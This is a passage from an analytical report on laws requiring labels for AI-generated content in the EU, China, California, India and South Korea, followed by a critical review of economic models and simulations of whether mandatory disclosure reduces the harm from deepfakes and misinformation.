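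The platform duty covers only provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Content Credentials seem most likely to qualify, while a company's proprietary watermark might not. But the signals that survived upload in Rijsbosch and colleagues' tests were the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can read. A platform could therefore meet California's rule and still miss a file that Google's detector would recognise. The platform doesn't have to investigate the origin of a file that arrives without provenance data.

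### India and South Korea

India has moved closer to the Chinese model. Amendments to its *Information Technology Rules*, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that create realistic synthetic audio or video to label it and embed a permanent identifier where technically feasible. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic, use technical measures to check the answers, and label synthetic content. The rules exempt routine, good-faith editing. The government dropped a 2025 draft requirement that labels fill at least a tenth of the screen. A platform that knowingly ignores the rules can lose its protection from liability for what users post, which gives it a strong reason to label too much.

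South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's. Businesses that offer generative AI must disclose that its output comes from AI, and must do so clearly when the output is hard to tell from reality. Artistic works can carry the notice in a way that doesn't interfere with people's enjoyment. The duty applies to businesses that develop AI or offer it in their products, but not to anyone who only uses such a product or to platforms that only host the output.

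| Place | Supplier of the AI tool | Person who posts | Platform | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Hidden mark and a means of detection | Visible label on deepfakes and some text; personal use exempt | Very large platforms must reduce systemic risks; marking is one listed option | August 2026 (December for marks from older systems); DSA risk duties August 2023 |
| China | Visible label and metadata | Must declare AI content | Must check and label, including suspected AI content | September 2025 |
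| California | Hidden disclosure, optional visible label, detection tool | No duty under the AI Transparency Act | Must find, show and keep standard provenance data | August 2026; platforms January 2027 |
| India | Label and embedded identifier | Must declare on large platforms | Large platforms must collect declarations, check them and label | February 2026 |
| South Korea | Disclosure, clearer for realistic output | No duty for ordinary users | No labelling duty for hosting alone | January 2026 |

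### The First Amendment and federal pressure on state laws

The First Amendment constrains American disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to suppress it. Courts are most lenient when a law requires purely factual and uncontroversial information in commercial speech, a standard from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*. They are much stricter about compelled statements on political or disputed subjects.

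A California law, AB 587, required large social media companies to report twice a year on their content policies, including whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In September 2024, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that these parts of the law probably violated the First Amendment. The court did not regard the reports as commercial speech, and thought they would force companies to take positions on contested political questions. California agreed in a settlement the following year not to enforce those parts. A state that required platforms to report how much "misleading" AI content they carry could face the same objection. A requirement to count files with an AI mark would be easier to defend, since platforms would not have to make political judgments.

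*Kohls v. Bonta* deals more directly with AI labels. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign ad with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged two 2024 California election laws. AB 2839 restricted deceptive election deepfakes and allowed satire only with a disclaimer. The disclaimer's text had to be at least as large as any other text on the screen, and on Kohls's video it would have filled the whole screen. Judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label certain election deepfakes. He ruled that it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post.

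Later rulings have differed. In *Babylon Bee v. Lopez*, a federal judge in Hawaii struck down that state's election deepfake law in January 2026. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a judge in Minnesota refused in January 2025 to suspend a similar law, but did not decide whether it was constitutional. The judge found that the law did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies, so he had no standing to sue, and that the other plaintiff had waited too long.

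California's AI Transparency Act should be easier to defend than the state's election laws. It applies regardless of a video's political message, and the information it requires, which system made the file and when, is factual. Platforms would mostly pass on data that someone else had attached. They could still argue that displaying this data alongside a user's post is not commercial speech, citing *X Corp.*, or that Section 230 protects them. None of the rulings above decided whether such a neutral notice is lawful.

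The federal government also threatens state rules. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. In March 2026 the White House recommended legislation that would displace many state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, though, so the duties California imposes stand unless Congress, a court or a valid federal regulation displaces them.

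### One video of a politician under three sets of rules

Suppose that in February 2027 someone uses a popular AI tool to make a realistic fake video in which a serving minister announces that an election has been postponed. The clip appears on a large platform that operates in all three places.

In the EU, the clip counts as a deepfake whatever its creator intended. The European Commission gives an AI video of a politician making a speech as one of its examples. The provider of the AI tool must mark the file. If a political consultancy made the clip, it must also add a label that viewers see straight away. Calling the video satire would do little to help the consultancy, because a plausible announcement in a realistic setting is not evidently a joke. If a private citizen made the clip for their own amusement, the AI Act does not require them to label it. The platform has no direct duty to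 add a label, but the DSA requires it to address risks such as false announcements about elections, and a prominent marking would be the natural first step.

In China, the AI tool must add both a visible label and metadata, and anyone who posts the clip, including a private citizen, must declare it. If the poster removes the metadata and doesn't declare the clip, a platform that finds traces of AI generation must still label it as suspected AI content. The label would probably not keep the video online, because China's 2022 rules on deep synthesis, its term for AI generation and alteration of media, prohibit using the technology to make or spread fake news. Labels in China help to trace and control content, whereas their supporters in Europe and America often present them as an alternative to removal.

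California requires the provider to embed the hidden disclosure in the clip and to offer a visible one, which the creator may refuse. The platform must find any standard provenance data and show users that AI generated the clip. If a campaign committee ran the clip as an advertisement, another state law, AB 2355, would require a notice that AI had generated or altered it. A private citizen would not have to include that notice, and since *Kohls* the state cannot enforce AB 2839 or AB 2655 against the citizen or the platform.

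Now suppose the creator films the clip off a screen with an ordinary phone and posts the copy, which lacks the original metadata. California's platform duty no longer applies, because there is no provenance data to show. In the EU, a watermark may have survived, but the platform can choose whether to look for it. Only the Chinese rules require the platform to label the copy based on other evidence, and that duty depends on the platform noticing that something is wrong.

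## Economic models of mandatory disclosure

A disclosure law is only worth having if people wouldn't disclose voluntarily, and the best-known economic result on the subject is that they mostly would. Sellers of good products disclose their quality, buyers grow suspicious of sellers who don't, and eventually nearly every seller discloses. Economists call this unravelling. It probably won't happen with AI content, and a disclosure law has to make up for whatever prevents it. Newer models add creators who can hide their use of AI and platforms that want engagement, and in several of these models a disclosure policy can make things worse.

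### Why honest sellers disclose without a law

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a monopolist who sells closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from the size of a box that it holds up to 100 apples, but only the seller knows the exact number. The seller may be vague but cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples after the sale and hold the seller to a guarantee. If the seller promises at least six apples, buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. By the same reasoning, a box with no label is probably empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number.

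The argument also works for other goods. If sellers whose goods differ in quality all make the same vague statement, buyers will pay them all the same price, which is at most the average value of their goods. The best seller in the group would earn more by proving its quality, so it does. That lowers the average for the rest and gives the next-best seller the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result, in which buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable.

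If unravelling worked for AI content, viewers would presume that any video not proven real was fake, people with real footage would prove it was real, and a labelling law would only add costs. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind unravelling, and several of them fail for AI content.

The most damaging problem for the unravelling argument is that sellers with good news, who must disclose first, often cannot prove it. For viewers who want real footage, the good news is that a camera recorded the scene. A photographer whose camera attaches no signed credential will struggle to prove this, and a writer has no comparable proof. AI-labelling rules instead require the people with bad news to disclose first. California's rule for camera makers, which starts in 2028, comes closer to meeting the theory's conditions.

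Grossman's assumption that sellers cannot lie also fails for AI-generated content. A creator can caption a generated clip as real footage and collect views before anyone checks, and deceived viewers cannot get a refund. Many people who share a clip don't know where it came from, so they cannot disclose its origin.

For voluntary disclosure to work, viewers must also be suspicious when a label is missing. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have a bad side effect that some consumers have never thought about. The firm is less likely to disclose when more consumers are unaware. Similarly, someone who watches a video of a flood without considering that it might be AI-generated draws no conclusion from a missing label.

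Finally, the prediction that sellers will disclose voluntarily assumes that buyers agree on what counts as better. Hotz and Xiao show that voluntary disclosure can break down when buyers' tastes differ. Their explanation involves price competition, which free posts don't have. Even so, the assumption is doubtful for AI content, since some viewers dislike AI art and others seek it out.

None of this is enough to justify a law, because mandatory disclosure can reduce welfare in several ways, which Dranove and Jin review. Jovanovic showed in 1982 that if sellers withhold information only because disclosing it is costly, a mandate produces more disclosure than is worth the cost. Matthews and Postlewaite found that sellers may avoid learning what they would have to reveal, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects. A platform that must label whatever AI content it finds has a similar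 reason not to look hard for it. Firms may also improve the feature they must disclose and neglect others. For example, creators might focus on avoiding an AI label and take less care to be accurate.

Creane, Jeitschko and Sim find that voluntary certification can also lower total welfare when it is costly or unreliable, because the average quality of uncertified goods falls and some good producers without a certificate leave the market. If viewers came to expect credentials, an honest photographer whose old camera can't attach them could leave the market for the same reason.

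### A model with hidden AI use

Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, model a platform that chooses between two ways of labelling AI content. It can rely on its own detector, or it can also require creators to disclose AI use and penalise those it catches hiding it. Each creator makes one post and picks the most profitable way to make it. The example below uses the values of c, β, r and k from the paper's figures, with illustrative values for v and δ.

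| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v | Quality of an AI-made post, where a human-made post is 1 | 0.9 |
| c | Cost of making a post without AI | 0.5 |
| δ | Cost of an AI-made post as a fraction of c | 0.5 |
| β | Probability that the detector classifies a post correctly | 0.6 |
| r | Share of revenue the platform keeps | 0.3 |
| f | Fraction of a post's value that survives an AI label | Evenly spread from 0 to 1 |
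| k | Fraction of the remaining value that survives when viewers learn the creator hid the AI use | 0.8 |
| p | Penalty for hiding AI use, if caught | Set by the platform |

A low f means that viewers strongly dislike labelled AI content, and f varies because some audiences care more about authenticity than others. According to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026), YouTube states that disclosure does not limit a video's reach or its ability to earn money, so at least on YouTube, the discount on labelled content has to come from viewers.

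Creators' expected profits are:

- Human-made post, with or without the rule: 1 − r − c
- AI-made post, no disclosure rule: (1 − r)[βfv + (1 − β)v] − δc
- AI-made post, disclosed under the rule: (1 − r)fv − δc
- AI-made post, hidden under the rule: (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc

Without a disclosure rule, the detector catches an AI post with probability β, and viewers then discount it. If the detector misses the post, it earns its full value. The detector also flags some human-made posts by mistake, but in the model their creators can appeal at no cost, an assumption that favors the platform.

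With no rule, creators use AI if their f is above a cutoff:

f₀ = [(1 − r)(1 − (1 − β)v) − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)βv]

A disclosure rule can split creators into three groups. Those with a low f work without AI, those in the middle use AI and hide it, and those with a high f disclose. The two boundaries are:

f₁ = [(1 − r)(1 − (1 − β)v + βp) − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)kβv]

f₂ = [(1 − β)v − βp] / [(1 − kβ)v]

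Raising the penalty squeezes the middle group. Once it is high enough, nobody hides, and the only boundary left is between human work and disclosed AI:

f₁₂ = [1 − r − c(1 − δ)] / [(1 − r)v]

In one example, a creator's audience keeps 70% of its interest in a post labelled as AI. The creator earns 0.200 working without AI and, with no disclosure rule, 0.267 using it, so the creator uses AI. Under a disclosure rule, the creator would earn only 0.191 by disclosing AI use but 0.214 by hiding it without a penalty, so the creator hides it. A penalty of about 0.043 cuts the profit from hiding to 0.196, which is less than the 0.200 from human work, so the creator goes back to working without AI.

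That penalty is just enough to deter every creator in the example. The totals are:

| Outcome | Detector only | Disclosure rule with deterring penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creators using AI | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| AI posts with a label, as a share of all posts | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| AI posts without a label, as a share of all posts | 19.0% | 0% |
| Transparency | 0.81 | 1 |
| Total creator profit | 0.243 | 0.226 |
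| Platform profit | 0.267 | 0.280 |
| Total content quality | 0.952 | 0.971 |

Wu and colleagues define transparency as one minus the share of posts that are AI-made and unlabelled. In their example, this measure rises to one, its maximum, but viewers see the same number of labelled AI posts as before. The same happens in the model whenever some creators work without AI under both policies and the penalty deters all hiding. Human-made posts then replace all the unlabelled AI posts, and the amount of labelled AI content doesn't change. The rule therefore works by discouraging AI use and does almost nothing to inform viewers.

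In the example, creators' profit falls by 7% and the platform's rises by 5%. Their combined profit falls slightly, from 0.510 to 0.506. Revenue rises, but creators' spending on making posts without AI rises by more, and the platform doesn't share that cost.

Wu and colleagues prove that a disclosure rule always reduces creators' total profit. This is because creators who use AI earn no more under the rule than before, whether they disclose it or hide it, and human work pays the same. But the result depends on the questionable assumption that viewers value unlabelled human work no more once the rule is in force. In Grossman's model, sellers disclose because proven quality earns a higher price. If viewers began to trust unlabelled posts more, human creators could gain from the rule, and so could anyone still hiding AI use.

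Mandatory disclosure pushes creators towards human work, so total content quality rises if AI content is worse than human content and falls if AI content is better. Quality here does not include truthfulness or any harm a post does.

### Optimal for the platform

In this paper, "optimal" disclosure means optimal for the platform's profit. The platform prefers a disclosure rule when AI quality and cost savings are both moderate. With the example's other values unchanged, it prefers the rule for v between about 0.64 and 1.36. Above that range, labels reduce engagement too much on content that viewers would otherwise have liked. Wu and colleagues also call disclosure counterproductive when AI quality is low, but below 0.64 no creator in the example would use AI anyway, so the rule would make no difference.

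The penalty that deters all hiding is:

p = [c(1 − δ)(1 − βk) + (1 − r)(βk − 1 + (1 − β)v)] / [β(1 − r)]

The penalty needed to stop all creators from hiding their use of AI increases with v, because better AI makes hiding more tempting. In the example, the platform needs no penalty until v reaches about 0.84, and at v = 1.3 it needs a penalty of 0.31. Above 1.3, the platform holds the penalty at 0.31 and lets some creators hide. When v passes about 1.88, it drops the penalty altogether, and 77% of creators hide their use of AI while the rest disclose it.

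A platform that was free to choose would have abandoned the rule at 1.36, well before it dropped the penalty. The lax enforcement therefore applies to a platform that has a rule it doesn't want, as it might under a legal mandate. The model implies that if a law made platforms adopt a disclosure rule but let them choose the penalty, most creators would eventually ignore the rule.

The rule also weakens the platform's incentive to improve its detector. Without the rule, better detection raises the platform's profit in the example as long as v is below about 1.36. Under the rule, better detection has no effect on profit while the penalty deters all hiding, and it reduces profit once some creators hide.

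The model leaves out the harm to people who believe a fake, and this omission matters more for social loss than anything the model includes. An AI post that escapes detection earns its full value, so a successful deception counts as good engagement.

The model also assumes that everyone who hides AI use is an ordinary creator who could post human-made content instead, but someone who fabricates a disaster has no real footage to post. Suppose a fake clip attracts twice the engagement of a human-made post (v = 2) and would be worthless with a label (f = 0). If the penalty is 0.043, enough to deter every ordinary creator in the example, posting the clip unlabelled still earns about 0.29. The penalty would have to exceed 0.74, about 17 times as much, before the faker would rather post nothing. A platform could therefore choose a penalty that gets almost everyone to comply but fails to deter the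 people the law was most concerned about.

### When lies are cheap

*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) distinguishes truthful content from lies. Producers in the model choose how much of each to publish and earn money from visits. Only a share ω of consumers can tell the two apart, and they ignore the lies. Lies cost a fraction θ of what truthful content costs to produce.

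If both groups of consumers value information equally, the condition for a market with only truthful content simplifies to ω + θ > 1. Producers tell the truth if enough people can spot lies or if lying saves them little money. If the sum is below 1, the share of lies in new content is:

P = 1 − [ωθ / ((1 − ω)(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, determines how much consumers' attention increases when there is more new content. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet set it to 0.5 in their figures.

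Suppose 60% of consumers can spot lies, and lies cost half as much as the truth. The share and the relative cost sum to 1.1, so nobody publishes lies. If AI cuts the relative cost to 30%, lies make up 59% of new content. Raising the share of consumers who can spot lies to 70% would eliminate them, while a fall to 55% would increase them to 73% of new content. These inputs are invented, but they show how a label with a modest effect on people's judgment could greatly reduce or increase the share of lies.

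Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect AI to reduce the relative cost of lying. They also presume, with less confidence, that it makes lies harder to spot overall, even though consumers can also use AI to detect them. They conclude that the quality of information may decline without adequate accountability, content moderation and protection of intellectual property. But they don't model any of these policies or a labelling duty, and they discuss regulation only at the end of the paper.

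*Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"* (Wei Li, 2025) suggests ways to add policy to that paper's model. Legal liability would raise the expected cost of lying, reliable provenance for established outlets would help consumers recognise trustworthy content, and better attribution would send more traffic back to the content's producers. Li also suggests that people in the model become informed by paying a cost to verify content, instead of the informed share being fixed in advance. Provenance data could then reduce that cost. Li adds that without even a rough calibration, readers cannot tell how large the effects might be or which matter most.

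An AI label may not raise ω at all, because informed consumers in this model know which content is false, and the label identifies only which content is AI-generated.

In the model, AI summaries of the news also reduce visits to the outlets that gathered it, so the outlets earn less and produce less. In the extreme case, nobody pays to gather new information. Accurate labels on every AI summary would do little about this unless they also sent readers to the source.

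### When partial coverage backfires

*A Model of Online Misinformation* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2024) includes regulation in its model. Users see an article in turn and decide whether to share it, ignore it or publicly object to it. They enjoy having their posts reshared and dislike being called out for spreading misinformation. The platform decides who sees what and tries to maximize engagement. It gets the most engagement from unreliable articles by showing them mainly to people who already agree with them, who are less likely to object.

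One policy in the model removes or tags a share of the false articles. Users then have good reason to trust the remaining articles more, and the platform responds by showing them to more people. The main example has equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users and an unreliable right-wing article:

| False articles removed or tagged | Who sees the rest | Average reach of a false article |
|---|---|---|
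| None | Right-wing users only | 50% of users |
| 20% | Right-wing users only | 40% |
| One third | Everyone | 67% |
| 60% | Everyone | 40% |

Catching more is therefore not always better. In this example, the policy is worse than doing nothing when the catch rate is between a quarter and a half. Acemoglu and colleagues judge the outcome by how far users' beliefs end up from the truth, which covers one part of social loss but not any delays or financial losses that follow.

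Another policy reveals an article's provenance, meaning its original source or context, such as the full speech behind a quotation, rather than whether AI made it. Each user then has some chance of spotting a false article but never mistakes a true one for false. Weak and strong versions of the policy help, but moderate ones can backfire.

In the example where the policy backfires, each user spots a false article 3 times in 16. The platform sends the article to one person, who can pass it to a second, who can pass it to everyone else. Together, these two people catch 34% of false articles. Everyone else knows that the article has passed two checks and shares it unless their own check shows it is false. In a large network, a false article reaches about 66% of users on average, compared with 50% under no policy. Removing 3 in 16 false articles centrally would have cut that share to about 41%.

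Strong provenance rules do better than equally strong removal because many people check independently, and one can catch what another missed. AI labels mostly lack this advantage, because when a platform fails to label a fake, no viewer sees a label. In that respect AI labels resemble the tagging policy, so the table is probably the better guide.

Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit found labels on about a third of deepfakes in risky searches, which would be in the harmful range. This is suggestive at most, since the limits of that range come from the numbers in the example. In the model, a tag also completely stops a false article and never affects a true one, whereas AI labels don't completely stop false content and sometimes affect true content. Users in the model are perfectly rational, and the backfiring depends on their knowing roughly how many fakes the policy catches, so people who never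 think about coverage might not become more trusting.

The same paper also considers a cap on the fraction of shared content that is misinformation. A regulator audits the platform and fines it for any violation it catches. Tightening a loose cap reduces misinformation, but past some point the platform would rather risk the fine than lose more engagement. A legal target for label coverage could fail in the same way unless audits and fines became tougher along with it.

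### A harm that origin labels miss

A platform can also manipulate people using content that is neither fake nor AI-made. In *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2023) study a platform that offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning their faults stay hidden for a while. A video series, for example, might be gripping at first and only later feel like a waste of time. The platform uses data on similar people to predict which products will seem glossy to this user, and the user doesn't realise that the platform knows this.

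The platform charges whatever the user thinks the product is worth. If the user thinks there is a 60% chance that it's good, the price is 0.6, even if the platform knows it's worth nothing. As long as no fault appears, the user becomes more confident and pays more. Suppose gloss hides faults for ten weeks on average, and they take another week on average to show once it has gone. The user keeps buying a glossy bad product for about 11 weeks, compared with one week for a bad product without gloss.

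Glossy products are always bad. When gloss fades quickly, the platform does better by avoiding them, so its knowledge benefits the user. When gloss lasts, the platform promotes them, which leaves the user worse off. A larger selection increases this harm because the platform has more glossy products to choose from.

The platform uses AI here to choose what to show, so it could manipulate a user with a real photograph that is correctly labeled. Disclosing what the platform knows might help, because users who understood this could treat any surprising recommendation as a sign of manipulation. The paper notes that in one such equilibrium the platform could not use its extra knowledge at all. Warning users about the recommendation system would therefore do more to prevent this harm than telling them how a post was made.

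### When a disclosure rule is worth its cost

Wu and colleagues' model omits the harm from unlabelled AI posts. As a rough allowance for it, suppose each of these posts does some average amount of damage, measured against the revenue from a human-made post. In the worked example, the rule eliminates unlabelled AI posts, which were 19% of all posts, and reduces the combined profit of creators and platform by about 0.004. The rule is worth having if the average damage exceeds about 2% of a human-made post's revenue.

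The answer changes quickly with the quality of AI. If v is 0.8, the rule raises combined profit even before counting damage, because it discourages content that viewers like less. If v is 1.2, the damage has to exceed 17% to justify the rule, because the rule discourages content that is better than what replaces it. The case for a disclosure rule in this model therefore weakens as AI improves, unless better AI also makes hidden posts more harmful.

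All of the benefit in this calculation comes from replacing unlabelled AI posts with human-made ones, so the thresholds are the same whether or not labels change anyone's beliefs. But the calculation assumes that harm is spread evenly across the unlabelled AI posts. If a few determined fakers do most of the damage and the penalty doesn't deter them, the rule mainly removes harmless posts. It could then score close to 1 on transparency and still leave society worse off, particularly if viewers came to trust the remaining fakes because everything else had a label.

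The theoretical case for a disclosure rule is strongest when AI content is no better than what would replace it and the penalty is large enough to deter people who profit from deception. Labelling must also catch either most fakes or so few that viewers don't start trusting unlabelled content.

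## Simulations that find lower social losses

A simulation starts from assumptions, as an economic model does, but a computer works out the consequences round by round. This makes it easier to include agents that learn or build reputations. In some simulations, transparency rises while social losses fall. The most direct example is the model of fake content on social media in *AI-Enabled Rent-Seeking* (Zhang and Zhang, 2025). This result is weaker evidence for disclosure laws than it appears, because "transparency" in the model means the share of content that is true, and the penalties for posting fakes could explain the whole result.

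### How the fakes disappear

Rent-seeking is the economists' term for making money by manipulating one's surroundings without creating anything of value. In the simulation, 50 to 100 agents do this by posting AI-generated fakes on a platform. In each of 100 rounds, every agent chooses how much fake content to post. The platform's transparency, S, which lies between 0 and 1, then changes:

S(t+1) = S(t) + γ − δR(t) + noise

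R is the average amount of fake content per agent. The parameter γ is the improvement each round from automated review and from tracing where content came from, and δ is the speed at which fakes erode transparency.

Agents earn less from fake content when S is high, because users can more easily tell what is real. They also earn less when their reputation is poor. Every agent starts with a reputation of 1 and loses 0.1 or 0.2 each time the platform catches it, which makes the platform more likely to catch it again. Agents also pay a tax on fake content and a fine when caught.

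The social loss in each round is:

L = φR² + ψ(1 − S)² + η × collateral damage

The first term measures wasted resources and attention, and the second measures the harm from unreliable information. Collateral damage is the harm the remedy itself causes, such as penalties on true posts that the platform mistakes for fakes. The Greek letters are weights.

Fake content starts near 1 and drops to almost 0 between rounds 15 and 20. Over the same period, S rises from about 0.3 to nearly 1 and the loss falls from a fairly high level to almost nothing. Zhang and Zhang conclude that moderate but effective regulation, together with reputation, can suppress fake content quickly.

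### Transparency as an outcome

The paper's appendix defines S as the proportion of true and verifiable information on the platform. No disclosure law sets that proportion directly. A platform could label every AI-made post and still have a low S if most of its posts were false, or have a high S without labels if people posted accurately. The rise in S therefore means that the fakes went away, but it doesn't show why.

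The fall in the loss adds little to this, because the loss formula contains 1 − S. With both weights set to 1 and collateral damage ignored, the loss falls from 1 + 0.49 = 1.49 at the start (R = 1, S = 0.3) to 0 at the end (R = 0, S = 1). Any policy that got rid of the fakes would produce the same drop. Ordinary users are only part of the background, so nobody in the simulation reads a label, believes a fake or makes a bad decision. The simulation therefore omits the most uncertain steps between a label and a smaller loss.

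The harm from wrongly penalising content is alone hard to reconcile with a loss near zero. The settings include a misclassification rate of up to 10%, and by round 20 nearly everything on the platform is true. At a 10% rate, the platform would be wrongly penalising about a tenth of all content. The loss could approach zero only if the rate were much lower or the formula gave this harm very little weight.

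Zhang and Zhang list disclosure among their policy tools and assume that disclosure and review reduce the extra profit from AI fakes. Their 324 combinations of settings vary the agents' patience, the reputation penalty, the misclassification rate, the tax, the chance of detection and the size of the fine, but not the amount of disclosure. The design also includes groups with strong and weak regulation, but the paper gives no separate results for these groups.

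The fines look like the most powerful of these tools. An agent's expected fine per unit of fake content is the chance of detection times a penalty multiplier. This expected fine ranges from 0.4 (20% × 2) to 4 (80% × 5), while the tax is never more than 0.3.

### The same result without disclosure

The paper's theory also fits its simulation poorly. Without noise, S stops changing only when γ = δR, so the theory predicts that fake content will settle at R* = γ/δ, which is above zero whenever γ is. In the simulation, however, fake content ends near zero, probably because S is capped at 1. Once S reaches that cap, the platform can stay there with no fake content.

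This is easier to see in a simplified version of the model, where agents ignore the future, have no reputations and earn no special profits from AI fakes. With convenient values for the remaining benefits and costs, each agent posts R = 1 − S − f, or zero if that is negative, where f is the expected fine per unit. Let γ be 0.1 and δ be 0.2, with no noise.

With no fine, the theory's steady state is R = 0.5 and S = 0.5. If S rises slightly, agents post fewer fakes, which raises S further, and the reverse happens if it falls. The steady state in this version is therefore a tipping point, although Zhang and Zhang describe theirs as stable. A platform ends up with no fakes if S starts above 0.5 and with only fakes if S starts below it.

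The table shows what happens to a platform that starts at S = 0.3, assuming that disclosure works by raising γ. This seems the natural assumption because γ includes the tracing of content.

| Policy | Tipping point for S | Final S | Final R | Final loss | Rounds taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Disclosure raises γ to 0.13 | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Disclosure raises γ to 0.15 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
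| Expected fine of 0.4, no disclosure | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The smallest fine in the paper's settings clears the platform of fakes without any disclosure. Strong disclosure also clears it without any fine, but slightly weaker disclosure fails completely. A simulation that applies both and ends with no fakes therefore cannot show which one removed them, or whether disclosure contributed at all.

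According to the appendix, S starts at 0.5, but the results describe a rise from about 0.3. Because the model has a tipping point, that difference can decide where the platform ends up, which makes the published result harder to trust. Average fake content is also close to zero by round 20, yet the paper describes high levels of fake posting that some agents begin to cut around round 50. Perhaps the charts come from different runs.

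Zhang and Zhang present their result as robust because it barely changed when they varied φ and ψ. But those weights appear only in the loss formula and agents don't take them into account, so varying them could not have changed how much fake content anyone posted. The final loss hardly moved because the weights were multiplying numbers close to zero. Varying γ, δ or the fines would have been more informative. In the stripped-down version, raising γ from 0.13 to 0.15 reverses the outcome.

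The values also do not come from data. Zhang and Zhang acknowledge that a lack of large datasets on this behaviour limits their ability to calibrate the model or check its predictions. The assumption that agents cannot escape a ruined reputation seems especially favourable to regulators, because on a real platform someone whose account has lost its standing can often open another.

The point about deterrence is still reasonable: people who post fakes for profit will stop if they expect to lose money. This supports detection and fines. Disclosure might help by making detection cheaper, but the simulation doesn't test this.

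### Low-quality content as pollution

Provenance has a clearer role in another 2025 simulation, which treats low-quality content as a kind of pollution. Consumers decide whether to pay to verify what they see, and a single platform decides how heavily to promote each type of content and how much to moderate.

In the model, AI replaces human labour in low-quality content but mostly complements it in high-quality content. With the standard settings, a 10% fall in the price of AI cuts the cost of low-quality content by about 9% and of high-quality content by about 3%. Cheaper AI therefore shifts production towards pollution. The simulated pollution level was 0.568 when the price of AI was 1.4 and 0.954 when it was 0.6.

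The theory identifies three market failures and proposes a remedy for each:

- Producers ignore the harm from low-quality content, so the state taxes it.
- The platform promotes whatever earns the most, so the law obliges it to give weight to users' welfare.
- Consumers verify too little, because each person's checking also improves the information available to others, so the law requires provenance standards.

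In a static world where the regulator has all the relevant information, these three policies together can achieve the best possible outcome. This is the stronger part of the argument for combining policies, because a tax on producers does not address consumers who verify too little.

But the theory assumes that a provenance standard makes public signals about *quality* more precise, whereas an AI label signals only origin. Broader provenance information, such as proof that a photograph came from a particular news agency, fits the assumption better.

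The simulation then compares six settings, using 100 producers and 300 consumers:

| Setting | Welfare | Pollution | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.05 | 0.774 | 0.312 |
| Stand-in for a tax | 78.68 | 0.663 | 0.323 |
| Cheaper verification | 79.29 | 0.612 | 0.236 |
| Technical intervention | 79.34 | 0.596 | 0.277 |
| Efficiency boost | 78.97 | 0.657 | 0.321 |
| Joint policy | 79.82 | 0.753 | 0.272 |

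Cheaper verification is probably the closest of these settings to a provenance standard, though none is labelled as one. It raised welfare by 1.6% and cut pollution by about a fifth, but it also produced the lowest trust of any setting. If lost trust counts as a social loss and the welfare figure doesn't fully include it, the benefit is smaller than that figure suggests.

The claim that combined policies outperform single ones is based on welfare and holds only for welfare. The joint policy had the highest welfare, 2.3% above the level with no intervention, and the best single policy achieved almost three quarters of that gain. Under the joint policy, trust fell and pollution barely decreased, while each single policy reduced pollution much more.

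It is also unclear whether such small differences are meaningful. The parameter list gives one random seed, and the policy comparison reports no repeated runs. A longer simulation with the same model reached a welfare score of 82.25, higher than the score for any policy in the table. The stand-in for a tax is a weak test of taxation because it raises the platform's share of revenue from all content instead of charging producers for low-quality content.

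The model includes an Information Pollution Index, which is meant to let regulators adjust policy as conditions change. In the simulation, the index correlated strongly with welfare (−0.839). But welfare loss is one of the index's four components, with a weight of 25%, so some of that correlation is built in, much as S was built into the loss formula above.

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) also simulates a market with human and AI producers, and AI's effect on welfare depends just as heavily on the assumed harm, which is the pollution caused by each piece of AI content. If that pollution is assumed to be low, wider use of AI only improves welfare, and a disclosure law has much less to fix.

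### Games between regulators, companies and users

Several newer models replace individual posters with whole groups that gradually switch to whichever strategy benefits them more. In *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI companies choose between real and false information, users choose whether to adopt it, and a regulator chooses whether to act. Its main finding is that neither regulation nor market incentives alone can curb misinformation.

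The model's own conditions are less strict. When the regulator acts and users adopt the information, companies settle on real information if

F(1 + α) + L₁ + R₁ > C₁

where F is the reward for honest companies, αF the punishment for dishonest ones, L₁ the reputation lost through false information, R₁ the revenue from real information and C₁ the cost of producing it. If L₁ + R₁ exceeds C₁, honesty can last with no regulator at all. Conversely, in the paper's example of successful coordination, reward and punishment add up to 15 and the cost is 10, so regulation would have been enough to keep companies honest. Whether coordination is necessary depends on numbers that Li and colleagues chose by hand.

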